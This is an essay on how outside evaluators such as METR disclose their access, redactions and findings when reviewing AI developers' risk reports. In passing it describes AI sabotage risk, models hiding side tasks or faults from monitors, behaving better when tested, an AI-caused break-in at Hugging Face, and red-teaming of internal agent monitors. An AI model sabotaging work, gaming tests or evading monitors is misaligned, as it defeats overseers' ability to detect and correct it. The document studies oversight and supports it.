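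OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the GPT-5 report before METR could publish it. The same condition applied that November to the report on a later model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, as METR disclosed at the top of that report. METR considered the later model a low-risk, incremental improvement and estimated that it could complete about half of the tasks that take a skilled person 2 hours 42 minutes. It is odd for a communications team to judge what must stay secret, since its job includes protecting the company's reputation.

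### Four questions about a redaction

Anthropic wrote a report on the risk that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models would sabotage people's work in ways that could lead to a catastrophe. In October 2025, it gave METR both the full text and the version it planned to publish, and asked METR to comment publicly on the cuts.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) answers four questions about redactions. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) answers the same four questions for a report on a later model.

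| Question | October 2025, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope: what did Anthropic remove? | Fairly small passages on filtering data, training models, differences between models and internal research | Five passages |
| Justification: does METR accept the stated reasons? | Yes, the passages were commercially sensitive or could help people misuse AI | Mostly, but two of the five labels were imprecise |
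| Balance: do the company's interests outweigh the public's? | Yes | Yes, although Anthropic could have published part of one passage at little cost |
| Materiality: did the cuts matter to METR's assessment? | Two did: an estimate of how far Anthropic had scaled up its models, and details of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4 | They had no large influence on METR's conclusions |

METR read the redactions closely enough to notice two minor imprecisions in Anthropic's labels. Anthropic had labelled one passage as intellectual property when it was only commercially sensitive, and another as "public safety" where METR would have added operational security.

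In October, METR thought that a missing estimate of "effective compute" was important but rightly kept secret. Effective compute means how much computing power a fixed set of older methods would have needed to reach the new model's performance. A small increase over the previous model would suggest that the new one wasn't dramatically more capable. METR recommended that Anthropic at least summarise this evidence, and the public report then mentioned that Anthropic had shared such an estimate with METR, but didn't give the figure.

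In March, METR used similar information to question a claim by Anthropic. The company argued that Opus 4.6 was similar enough to Opus 4.5 that it was very unlikely to have dangerous goals. METR had seen private details of the changes in scale and training and had measured the models' abilities itself, and it thought the differences might be too large for Opus 4.5's behaviour to offer strong assurance about Opus 4.6. Outsiders can't check that judgement either, but an evaluator's agreement with a company is more credible if it has also used that company's confidential information against it.

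Both reviews agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was very low, though METR reached that conclusion only after a lot of argument. An earlier version of the October review raised 17 minor and 6 significant issues, while the published version raised 9 minor and 3 significant ones. Between the two versions, Anthropic fixed or explained some of the issues, and METR found new ones. A similar comparison of earlier and published findings would have helped readers of the PCAOB's 2025 results, which were suspiciously good.

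METR disclosed even more about its drafts in 2026. Anthropic revised its report on Opus 4.6 after METR reviewed it, so METR (2026) published separate reviews of the February and March versions and recommended the review of the February version. Readers can therefore see which faults Anthropic fixed only after METR pointed them out.

### Private evidence that left no gap

Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions from METR for the March review, and some of the answers changed METR's verdict. For example, METR had objected that Anthropic hadn't analysed why the new model was less likely than its predecessors to refuse to help with AI safety research. Anthropic then explained the cause, and METR marked the objection as resolved by private correspondence.

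In another answer, Anthropic told METR that its SHADE-Arena experiment had methodological problems and that the model's real performance was probably lower than reported. SHADE-Arena tests whether a model can carry out a suspicious side task without anyone noticing. The answer made METR slightly less worried about the model but slightly more worried about undetected errors in Anthropic's other experiments.

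METR published both of these points but didn't judge whether Anthropic should have included its private answers in the report. The four questions apply only to passages that a company writes and then blacks out, not to facts it never wrote into the document.

Counting redactions can miss much of what a developer leaves unpublished. Anthropic's February risk report argued that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (May 2026), Anthropic didn't ask METR to comment on any redactions, so by this count the report would seem more open than the one with five. Yet its argument depended heavily on unpublished evaluations, internal monitoring for signs of faster research, and a staff survey that Anthropic only summarised.

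METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low but thought Anthropic's evidence was inadequate to show this. Among other faults, the survey was too small, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". With only that evidence, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It agreed because of its own evaluations and the lack of public reports that the model had automated research in any key field. If METR had published only its result, readers would have seen an endorsement of Anthropic's report and none of the criticism.

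METR also published its Frontier Risk Report on Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI that May. It gave each company a private report first, according to the thread reposted in Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report* (2026). In one sentence at the top of the public report, METR stated that, except where noted, none of the companies had removed anything important to its conclusions. Any verifier could write such a sentence with almost no effort, and it spares readers from worrying about trivial redactions.

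### Several accounts of the Hugging Face hack

Outsiders had more sources of information when METR investigated the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models in August 2026. They could read OpenAI's own technical account as well as METR's report, and Hugging Face, as the victim, could have objected if either had understated the damage. METR's president, Chris Painter, also gave the US Senate written testimony about the incident on 30 September, according to METR's list of publications.

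Readers can compare these accounts and look for contradictions, but they can't do this with an assessment of how fast a company's research is going, because only the company has the records.

METR also worked with Redwood Research, another AI safety group, on a three-week search for weaknesses in the system that monitors OpenAI's internal AI agents. Bot Mutiny reports that they found vulnerabilities in the system as it stood on or before 21 July. OpenAI says it has patched those that affected its working systems, but METR hasn't verified this. Most published assessments include less information about the developer's response.

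### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

In its assessment of 5 November 2026, METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. This matters for safety because a company that uses its models to help build better ones could develop them faster than anyone can test them.

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on the assessment for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. Anthropic also showed them test scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), METR didn't ask to try the unreleased models.

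This was more access than METR had expected, but Anthropic could still refuse individual requests. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR hadn't yet reached any conclusion about that split. A redaction statement normally covers only evidence that the verifier saw, so readers know about the dropped check only because METR chose to mention it.

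METR also disclosed that one member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic during this period, received an offer and declined it. Bot Mutiny adds that a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

### What METR concluded about the speed-up

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The finding covers well-specified tasks, whose results are fairly easy to grade. METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. News coverage left out much of this. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) said Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier.

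The main public evidence is an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. Anthropic's version of this index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). But the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 when METR changed its assumptions about the benchmarks, and it was 1.4 when METR included other developers' models.

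METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the speed-up by October 2026. If models are improving at twice the old rate, and the causes add together, Anthropic's models would be improving at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI's help. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change, but thought causes other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025. It also found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, although researchers described "signs of life".

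### What Anthropic removed in November

METR included a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. The evidence it had seen but couldn't describe publicly included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) and *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) examine the published report closely and give a good idea of which conclusions the redactions affect most. Cotra works at METR but wasn't on this project and hadn't seen the unredacted version.

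| METR's finding | What outsiders can examine | What Anthropic removed |
|---|---|---|
| Models are improving about twice as fast | The benchmark index, including unreleased models | A wide range of other evidence for the speed-up |
| AI causes most of the speed-up | Remarks by staff and some informal polls | METR's reasons for believing this |
| No bottleneck has appeared that would prevent further acceleration | The finding itself | The analysis of possible bottlenecks |

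Anthropic did let METR publish something valuable in the first row. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at released models could argue that the pace had not changed apart from one jump, with the Mythos model. That argument is much harder to sustain when the unreleased models are included.

The redactions may also have limited readers' understanding of the speed-up's cause more than of its size. METR saw all the private evidence and still considered anything from about 1.3 to 3 unsurprising, which isn't much narrower than the 1.1 to 2.9 from the public benchmark analysis. The two ranges measure different things, so the comparison is rough. But outsiders have almost no way to check the 80% figure or to judge whether research will keep getting faster.

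Readers can at least check some of the published numbers against each other. Cotra works out how much AI must help each researcher if models are improving twice as fast. Progress comes from better algorithms and more computing power, and only the algorithmic part has sped up. If each used to supply half the progress, algorithms must now be improving three times as fast, because 0.5 + (3 × 0.5) = 2.

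Finding better algorithms also takes computing power for experiments. In Cotra's simple model, researchers must do four times as much work to double their discoveries, and nine times as much to triple them. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra estimates four to nine times, then raises this to about ten because the easy ideas run out sooner.

Anthropic's staff answered about 12 on average in polls where they voted with emoji. The match proves little, because Cotra thinks much higher or lower figures are plausible and METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

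### Which agreement applied

Judging only by the dates, an agreement older than the narrow October terms probably covered this assessment. METR stated in both this assessment and the companion review it published the same day that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information.

Neither an estimate of algorithmic progress nor an account of what is slowing research down obviously belongs in any of the categories Anthropic named in October. Under the narrower terms, Anthropic might have had to leave in more of the evidence, which could have mattered a great deal to readers.

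### How 1.97 became "not yet by a factor of 2"

METR's companion review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), concerns a report that Anthropic published in August. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic said in the report that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code the company was adding to its products, and that AI was making its research significantly faster but hadn't yet doubled its speed.

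METR could compare the public version with the private one. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from the private figures for one leading indicator. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

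The public sentence would be true whether the speed-up was 1.97 or 1.1, though those would be very different situations. The table shows how long a company would take to make the progress that used to take it a year.

| Speed-up | Is "not yet by a factor of 2" true? | Time to make a year's worth of the old progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | Yes | 332 days |
| 1.5 | Yes | 243 days |
| 1.97 | Yes | 185 days |
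| 2 | No | 183 days |

Readers could use the sentence to rule out a speed-up of 2, which differs from 1.97 by about three days, but not to tell 1.97 from 1.1, a difference of almost five months. Someone who guessed 1.3 from the August report would have had no reason to think they were wrong.

Anthropic's "not yet" was probably its honest best guess, because the 1.97 came from one indicator and the company suspected that its overall estimate was too high. The public also didn't have to rely on that sentence for long, since Anthropic gave a figure of at least 1.5 in September, in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, as Mowshowitz notes. But in August it could have written, without revealing any training method, "Our central estimate is just under 2. It is probably too high, but the true figure could be above 2."

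The number two matters because Anthropic uses it in its safety policy. According to Cotra, the policy sets a threshold at progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, if AI is plausibly the cause. A figure of "less than two" therefore also suggests that progress is below the threshold. METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

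By early November, Anthropic was telling potential investors in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thinks it already has. The published evidence doesn't settle this, because METR compared recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, which may have been unusually slow for Anthropic. The speed-up could be smaller when measured against the company's fastest earlier rate. Outsiders also can't check whether AI caused the speed-up, which is the other half of the test, because Anthropic redacted METR's reasons.

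California's rules on redactions and misleading statements might not have covered any of this, because they don't require a redaction note for a vague sentence and Anthropic probably wrote this one in good faith. METR noticed the difference because it had read both versions.

It published the comparison on 5 November. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says the August report covers the situation as of 15 July, which was 113 days earlier. If Anthropic was moving at twice its old speed, it made as much progress in that time as it would once have made in more than seven months, so a correction that would have been reasonably prompt in 2024 is now rather late.

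### When a redaction statement isn't enough

In March, METR said that the redacted passages hadn't much influenced its conclusions, and readers lost little by believing it. In November, it said that the redacted passages had substantially influenced its conclusions. Brinsa quotes its admission that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

There are some good reasons to trust that judgement. METR took no payment, stated its terms and disclosed an awkward conflict of interest. According to Mowshowitz, its team hadn't expected a substantial speed-up, so it wasn't simply confirming its own prediction. However, METR acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. It gave its opinion of every cut in March, but in November it reported Anthropic's reason without endorsing it, as Brinsa notes.

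Readers also have to trust METR's judgement, not just its honesty. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure about them. The METR team itself didn't fully agree, and a second, equally honest team might look at the same files and decide that the speed-up was only 1.3.

Anthropic said it made the cuts because the information "could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for its safety policy, made the same argument on X and accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. The argument is strongest for the analysis of bottlenecks. A rival that learned which part of Anthropic's research was holding up the rest, and how Anthropic planned to fix it, could save months of trial and error. This might speed up the whole industry, which is the danger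 METR was assessing.

The bottlenecks are also what outsiders most need to know about to judge whether research will keep accelerating. But outsiders don't need the details a rival would want. Suppose Tarn studies nine private indicators at Larkfield. It could write, "Six imply a speed-up above 1.5, two imply less, and we couldn't interpret the last. We looked for four kinds of bottleneck and found one, which we expect to last less than a year." Other developers would learn that Larkfield is moving quickly, but not how. Readers would know whether the hidden evidence mostly agreed, which they can't learn from METR's list of missing items.

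Larkfield might still object, and as long as access is voluntary it could refuse to let Tarn in next time. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but accepts them if there would have been no report without them. That view is reasonable for one assessment, but harder to accept if every company learns that it can offer deep access, remove most of the evidence and still get credit for openness.

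More people could also read the evidence without it becoming public. Mowshowitz supports a proposal for Congress to subpoena Anthropic, and thinks Congress should ask for the full report. A gentler option is for Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, to use its existing authority to request an outside review of the company's risk reports. Mowshowitz noted that it hadn't done so for the August report. The Trust could ask a second evaluator to read what METR read and say whether it reaches the same conclusion.

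## Proposed standards for what evaluators and developers should disclose

METR has had to negotiate with each company over what it may publish, and the terms have changed from one report to the next. Four proposals published since December 2025 would make disclosure more uniform. They largely agree that outsiders should learn how an evaluator checked a developer and what the evaluator concluded, but differ on how much of the evidence to publish.

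### Four levels of assurance

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much an auditor had to take on trust. A high level doesn't mean that the developer is safe. For example, an auditor could find at AAL-2 that a company's safeguards are terrible, and readers would have more reason to believe that finding than one made at AAL-1.

Suppose Larkfield says that an engineer reviews every change its model L-5 makes to the company's training code. The last column of the table gives invented examples of how Tarn might check this claim.

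| Level | What the auditor does | Feasible in January 2026? | How Tarn might check Larkfield's claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on information from the company and mainly assesses a particular system | Yes, as the peak of current practice | Reads the review policy and the figures that Larkfield sends |
| AAL-2 | Sees more private information, relies less on the company's statements and considers risks across the company | A near-term goal | Interviews engineers and compares a sample of changes with the review records |
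| AAL-3 | Takes still less for granted and checks more of the company's systems and processes | No | Collects the records of every change itself |
| AAL-4 | Rules out significant deception by the company | No | Establishes that nobody forged the records or hid a second training system |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier developers in general and AAL-2 for the most advanced ones. METR's November assessment of Anthropic looks closer to AAL-2 because METR staff held interviews and studied internal data. However, they examined only one question, not the company's risks as a whole.

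If auditors published the assurance level beside each result, a reader who saw "AAL-1" would know that the auditor had not ruled out deception by the developer. But higher levels cost more, and a developer that pays for its own audit may settle for a low one.

### What the public would get from an audit

The full audit report would follow a standard structure covering the scope, assurance level, conclusions, reasoning and any recommendations. Boards, executives and sometimes regulators would read all of it, while the public would get a summary or a redacted version. Unlike a summary, the redacted version would show readers where something is missing, as in California.

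Auditors would also have to disclose their financial relationships and state the assumptions behind each finding. For example, Tarn might write that its conclusion holds only while engineers review L-5's changes. If readers then learned that Larkfield had dropped the reviews in March, they would know that the February finding no longer applied.

The developer could correct factual errors in a draft but not put undue pressure on the conclusions. For the most sensitive files, Brundage and colleagues suggest letting only part of the audit team read them on site, or having an AI system summarise them for the auditors. The public report should mention any such summary, especially if the developer's own model wrote it.

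Brundage and colleagues want companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to pay for public assessments of auditors' work, which would help outsiders somewhat in judging the auditors. They also propose a body like the PCAOB that could revoke an auditor's accreditation.

They expect private information to become more important, for four reasons:

- Developers may keep their most dangerous models for internal use or for selected customers.
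- Criminals and governments already misuse AI, so developers may publish less about how their models could cause harm.
- Systems made of several interacting models will be harder to understand from their final answers.
- More capable models may deceive people or deliberately do badly in tests.

These are good reasons to give auditors deep access, but only the fear of misuse is a reason to withhold what they find from the public. If L-5 never leaves Larkfield, outside scientists can't test it themselves, so they need Tarn's evidence even more than they would for a model on sale.

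### The AI Evaluator Forum's conditions

The AI Evaluator Forum is a network of organisations that test AI systems. Transluce, a non-profit evaluator, founded and chairs the Forum, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. In December 2025 the Forum published AEF-1, a standard and checklist of minimum operating conditions for independent evaluations. According to METR's *November 2025 Progress Report* (2025), the standard covers independence, access and transparency. METR's staff helped to write the standard.

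Nine months later the Forum set out what embedded evaluators need, in an open letter that more than 200 people have signed. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) cites AEF-1 as an example of how to turn such conditions into a standard. The letter's main demands are:

- **Access:** Evaluators see what senior employees doing similar risk assessments see, except for sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties. They can also talk to staff one on one.
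- **Independence:** The company doesn't own or govern the evaluator, do other significant business with it, or make its pay depend on its findings.
- **Publication:** Evaluators have full editorial control. They disclose their methods, findings, access and terms, and companies let them release their evidence.
- **Redaction:** The company can remove material only to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, privacy, security or public safety, and only through a time-limited process.
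- **Protection:** The company can't retaliate over unflattering findings, and funding continues even if the findings are bad.

One-on-one conversations would seem to rule out the company observers that AI companies and evaluators have discussed. Under the letter's proposals, evaluators could also report disagreements. If Tarn thinks the risk from L-5 is high and Larkfield's safety team thinks it is low, readers would learn both opinions instead of a compromise.

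The redaction rule is much narrower than the right to remove "any non-public information" that METR accepted for its November report. But Larkfield could still call almost any detail of its training a critical interest, and the letter doesn't say who would settle a dispute. "Time-limited" describes the process of redacting, so it would require Larkfield to make its cuts promptly but not to restore them later.

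Adopting a standard doesn't guarantee good terms. The Forum counts METR's Frontier Risk Report as an early use of AEF-1, yet METR let companies leave that project without anyone finding out. A completed checklist is still useful if it discloses weak terms that readers would otherwise have missed.

### Gaps in the conflict-of-interest rules

AEF-1 includes a question about whether anyone working on an evaluation will "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors". Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, points out that this question misses many competing interests. A member of Tarn's team could have left Larkfield last month, or be considering a job offer from it, and truthfully answer no. By contrast, the journal PNAS treats competing interests as relevant if they arose in the 48 months before an author submitted a paper.

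Bak-Coleman found such cases in published work. METR answered no to the question in its November report on Anthropic, although one team member had discussed a job there. Another METR employee contributed to the Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI, soon after leaving OpenAI, and this isn't in the report's checklist. A co-author of Transluce's mental-health evaluation of GPT-4o had consulted for OpenAI and was listed as a contributor to that model's system card.

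The standard also prohibits the developer under evaluation from controlling the evaluator, but it doesn't expressly prohibit the developer's rivals from doing so. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire is now one of OpenAI's embedded assessors. If Anthropic still holds the shares, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose them. The public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. A rival's influence would probably make an evaluator's findings harsher, so a reader who worried only about leniency could miss it.

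American heart specialists have a stricter rule for the panels that write their medical guidelines. A panellist with ties to a company that makes a competing drug can join the discussion but can't vote on the recommendations those ties affect.

Bak-Coleman also lists gaps involving relatives and friends, and donors with undisclosed stakes in AI companies. For example, none of the checklist's specific questions would require an evaluator to disclose having given a sister shares in Larkfield.

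AEF-1 has a general rule that evaluators must clearly disclose relevant conflicts of interest. An honest evaluator could therefore report the sister's shares without being asked about them, much as METR disclosed the job discussions elsewhere in its November report. But people tend to answer only the questions they are asked, and someone may sincerely think an old consulting job is irrelevant. The Forum could close the employment gap by adding one question: "In the past four years, has anyone on the team worked for, advised or discussed a job with the developer or its competitors?"

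The hope of future access is much harder to deal with, because nearly every evaluator wants the company to invite it back. METR's Frontier Risk Report was unusually frank about this. METR said that its work depends on strong relationships with the companies, and that this affected how often it contested redactions. It left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment, and it tried not to invite obvious comparisons between companies. METR stood by its conclusions. Its account gave readers more information about the pressure on its judgement than a yes-or-no answer could have.

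### Whether evaluators are too close to the companies

The checklist is part of a larger dispute over evaluators' independence. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argued that the Forum's twelve member organisations are closely tied to the AI industry and to one another. Many grew with money from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has funded much research on AI risk. One METR board member had been a founding adviser at Transluce, and the head of Guidelight, another Forum member, once advised OpenAI on policy and ethics.

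Gyges makes a similar complaint about METR, using METR's own disclosures. Some METR staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and METR works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges notes that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would generally have a conflict of interest.

People involved in the Forum's work answered Bak-Coleman's first post by pointing to AEF-1, which became the subject of the second. A reader's comment under the LessWrong post *why ai evaluation regimes are bad* defends evaluators more directly. The reader argues that expertise is rare, so people will move between companies and the bodies that check them, as they do in finance. The reader concludes that critics should object to particular decisions by evaluators instead of inferring bad behaviour from their associations.

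A former job at OpenAI doesn't prove bias, and a strict ban on such ties would exclude many of the people who understand these models best. But asking someone to disclose a former job is not an accusation. Bak-Coleman's case therefore supports better disclosure more strongly than it shows that companies have captured the evaluators. METR's account of the Frontier Risk Report is better evidence of influence than any list of former employers, because it describes actual decisions.

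Anthropic agrees that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate. Brundage and colleagues would add waiting periods for people who move in either direction between AI companies and auditors.

### Cotra's case for publishing the evidence

Brundage and colleagues want experts to examine private information and publish conclusions that outsiders can rely on, as financial auditors do. Cotra doubts this can work yet for the risk of losing control of AI. Financial auditors check accounts against settled rules, but AI companies' claims about this risk are mostly too vague to prove or disprove, and no company's public claims cover all the important questions.

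Cotra therefore wants outside investigators to spend less effort verifying companies' claims and more producing new evidence, and to publish that evidence as fully as possible. Readers would still have to trust METR not to lie, but they could decide for themselves what the evidence means.

Cotra expects that AI companies could then copy one another's safety methods, outsiders could spot evaluators who are friendly to the companies, and scientists outside the industry could help set safety standards. These scientists would also suffer from a catastrophe, but they gain much less from faster progress than company employees do, so they would probably weigh safety and speed differently.

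Suppose Tarn gives L-5 600 programming tasks that tempt it to hide a fault in its own code. Under an approach that relies on expert conclusions, the public might read, "The risk that L-5 conceals faults is low (AAL-2)." Under Cotra's approach, Tarn would publish something like this:

"L-5 hid a fault in nine of 600 tasks. Larkfield's monitoring system caught six of the nine. The tasks and L-5's answers are attached."

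One reader might find this alarming, because if L-5 does 10,000 tasks a day and hides faults at the same rate, it would get about 50 past the monitor every day. Another might examine the tasks and decide that they tempted L-5 to hide faults far more than ordinary work would. Tarn may have considered both points before calling the risk low, but readers of the one-line verdict couldn't know that or challenge the reasoning.

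Cotra admits that limited time and redactions will keep evaluators from publishing some evidence. The argument also concerns loss of control and works less well for misuse. If Tarn found that L-5 could help someone make a dangerous virus, publishing L-5's answers would be reckless, however much other scientists could learn from them. Publishing experts' conclusions would be better in that case.

Apollo Research, which studies whether models secretly work against their developers, proposes in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that evaluators verify or falsify developers' safety claims and report the results publicly. Cotra thinks this approach is premature. It might encourage developers to be more precise. Larkfield would have to replace "our monitoring is effective" with a claim that Tarn could test, such as "our monitor catches at least 95% of hidden faults". Tarn would reject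 that claim because the monitor caught only two-thirds of the hidden faults in the results above. But if Larkfield chose which claims to submit, it could leave out any about the monitor.

Whether an evaluator should publish its evidence or only its conclusion should depend on how much experts agree about the test. Readers can probably rely on Tarn's conclusion about whether Larkfield skipped a test that it had promised to run. But whether L-5 might escape human control is still a research question, and competent people may interpret the evidence differently, so readers need to see it. Current practice falls well short of this standard even at METR, where Cotra works, since Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative in November.

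### Fifteen disclosures about models used inside a company

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* addresses what developers should themselves publish about models they use for work that shapes their own AI research, development or infrastructure, even if customers can use the same models. A faulty or hostile model used this way could tamper with safety research or its successor's training data.

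The paper proposes 15 disclosures in four groups.

| Group | What the developer would disclose |
|---|---|
| Capabilities | How its internal models relate to its public ones; their scores on a few tests relevant to automating AI research; the share of internal computing power spent on running them; any large differences in ability, for example at hacking |
| Use | What kinds of task they do; how long they work without human direction; what share of changes to the training process an expert reviews, and how |
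| Safeguards | What safeguards the company uses; how it has tried to defeat them; how the models score on tests for misaligned behaviour and on how easily people can monitor them |
| Governance | Which uses it prohibits; its rules and reporting channels for staff; what behaviour it watches for and how it would respond; how it reviews its practices; roughly how many people have access, and how senior they are |

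Developers would give the public summaries or redacted versions. They would share more sensitive details with trusted third parties under confidentiality agreements, or with regulators in private reports. For instance, a developer could tell auditors immediately that an unreleased model belongs to a new family, and tell the public after a short delay.

A developer can also make a figure less revealing without deleting it. Suppose L-5's share of the computing power Larkfield uses to run models internally rises from 30% to 70%. Larkfield could tell the public that the share has more than doubled and give the exact figures to a regulator. The paper warns that even a summary might lead rivals to speed up their own internal use of AI, and in that case it recommends keeping the information private.

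Descriptions of safeguards carry an unusual risk, because a misaligned model could use them to get around the safeguards. Larkfield should therefore not disclose exactly how its monitor works, but it could safely disclose that testers attacked the monitor for three weeks, found four weaknesses and confirmed that Larkfield had fixed them. In a real case, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities.

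The paper is less convincing on autonomy. It would share the more sensitive details of how independently models work only with trusted third parties, and it counts bad publicity among the risks that high-level summaries can reduce. But embarrassment isn't a good reason for secrecy, and it isn't grounds for redaction under California's rules. If L-5 often changes training code for nine hours without human direction, disclosing that would tell the public a good deal about the risk while revealing very little to rivals.

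To limit the work involved, developers could report test scores with each major update to an internal model or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner. That is frequent enough to be useful, but because developers would be reporting on themselves, readers would want to know whether an outsider had checked the reports, and how thoroughly.

### Why a result needs a statement of access

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) examines how to ensure that outside evaluators' access to AI companies produces useful results. Readers can't judge whether it has unless the evaluator describes that access. According to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026), three researchers carried out the only outside investigation of the Hugging Face hack, over six days at OpenAI's offices. They worked from seven questions agreed in advance and couldn't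 question the main model involved. Their report is still valuable, but it would be a mistake to read it as the result of an open-ended inquiry.

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) explain in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside evaluators often have limited access, information and time, which makes their work less rigorous. The EU's Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't specify what that means in practice. Apollo Research (2026) adds that some models can recognise a test and may behave better during it. An evaluator with "black-box" access sees only the model's answers and might be fooled, while one with "white-box" access can also inspect the calculations inside the model.

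Suppose Tarn tests 100 models, 20 of which hide dangerous behaviour, and never wrongly accuses the other 80. With black-box access, it catches 12 of the 20, so eight of the 88 models that get a clean report (9%) are dangerous. With white-box access, it catches 18, so two of the 82 models that get a clean report (2.4%) are dangerous. Tarn would write "we found no hidden dangerous behaviour" in both cases, although a model with a clean report is almost four times as likely to be dangerous if Tarn had only black-box access. These numbers are invented, but readers of a real report would also struggle to judge the remaining risk if it didn't state the evaluator's level of access.

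Goyal and colleagues measured how much difference access makes. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to act as auditors, and varied how much of a model's inner workings a probe could access, how many queries it could make and how large it was. The probe's size represented the auditor's computing power.

| The auditor's task | Models audited | What helped most |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups of people | 1,650 small classifiers | More queries and larger probes |
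| Detect when a developer passes off a model's answer to one input as its answer to another | 1,500 small classifiers | Access, especially to the early layers inside the model |
| Detect lies in a chatbot's replies | Four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters | Access to the first hidden layer, with modest help from more queries and larger probes |

The main result is that an auditor can sometimes make up for shallow access with more queries or computing power, but how well this works depends on the task. Deeper access didn't always help with kinds of lies that the probes hadn't been trained on, while larger probes still helped.

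This result rests on several assumptions. The researchers had the right answers they needed to train and score the probes, but a real auditor usually doesn't. Two of the three tasks used small classifiers, which are far simpler than L-5. The scores also reflect only the probe designs the researchers tried, so a cleverer auditor might achieve more with the same resources. Tarn can't use the study to determine how much access it needs at Larkfield, but the study is a good reason for Tarn to report more than the type of access.

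An assurance level would help, but it can't convey all this detail. Two audits could both reach AAL-2 even if one team spent two weeks with the model and the other spent three months. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the Canadian government department ISED, recommends that evaluators also state the purpose of a test and what kind of use it represents. This is useful because a test of ordinary use may provide little evidence about what a determined attacker could do.

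Tarn could disclose all of this in a few sentences: "We tested whether L-5 lies to ordinary users. Over two weeks we asked it 3,000 questions, the most Larkfield allowed, and read its answers and reasoning. We couldn't inspect its internal calculations." Larkfield would struggle to argue that any of this is a trade secret.

### Agreement and dispute among the proposals

The four proposals agree more than their different subjects might suggest, but the groups behind them overlap. METR and Transluce staff helped write the auditing paper, and its lead author, Miles Brundage, signed the Forum's letter. Cotra works at METR, whose staff contributed to AEF-1. The proposals' agreement is therefore less impressive than it would be if they came from separate groups. The overlap also makes their disagreement about evidence more interesting, because it can't simply be a dispute between rival groups.

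Under any of these standards, even an excellent report on one evaluation can't show that the developer refused another. Outsiders would need a public register to learn about refusals.

In the table, "internal-use paper" means the one with the 15 disclosures.

| Item | Brundage and colleagues | AI Evaluator Forum | Cotra | Internal-use paper | Agreement or dispute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope and access | Publish the scope and the assurance level | Publish the access and the wider terms | Explain the methods carefully | Concerns developers' own disclosures | Agreement |
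| Conclusions | Publish | Publish, under the evaluator's full control | Publish, with the reasons | Publish high-level answers | Agreement |
| Evidence | Full report for the board and sometimes regulators, with a summary or redacted version for the public | Publish, apart from permitted redactions | Publish as much as possible | Sensitive details only for trusted third parties and regulators | Dispute |
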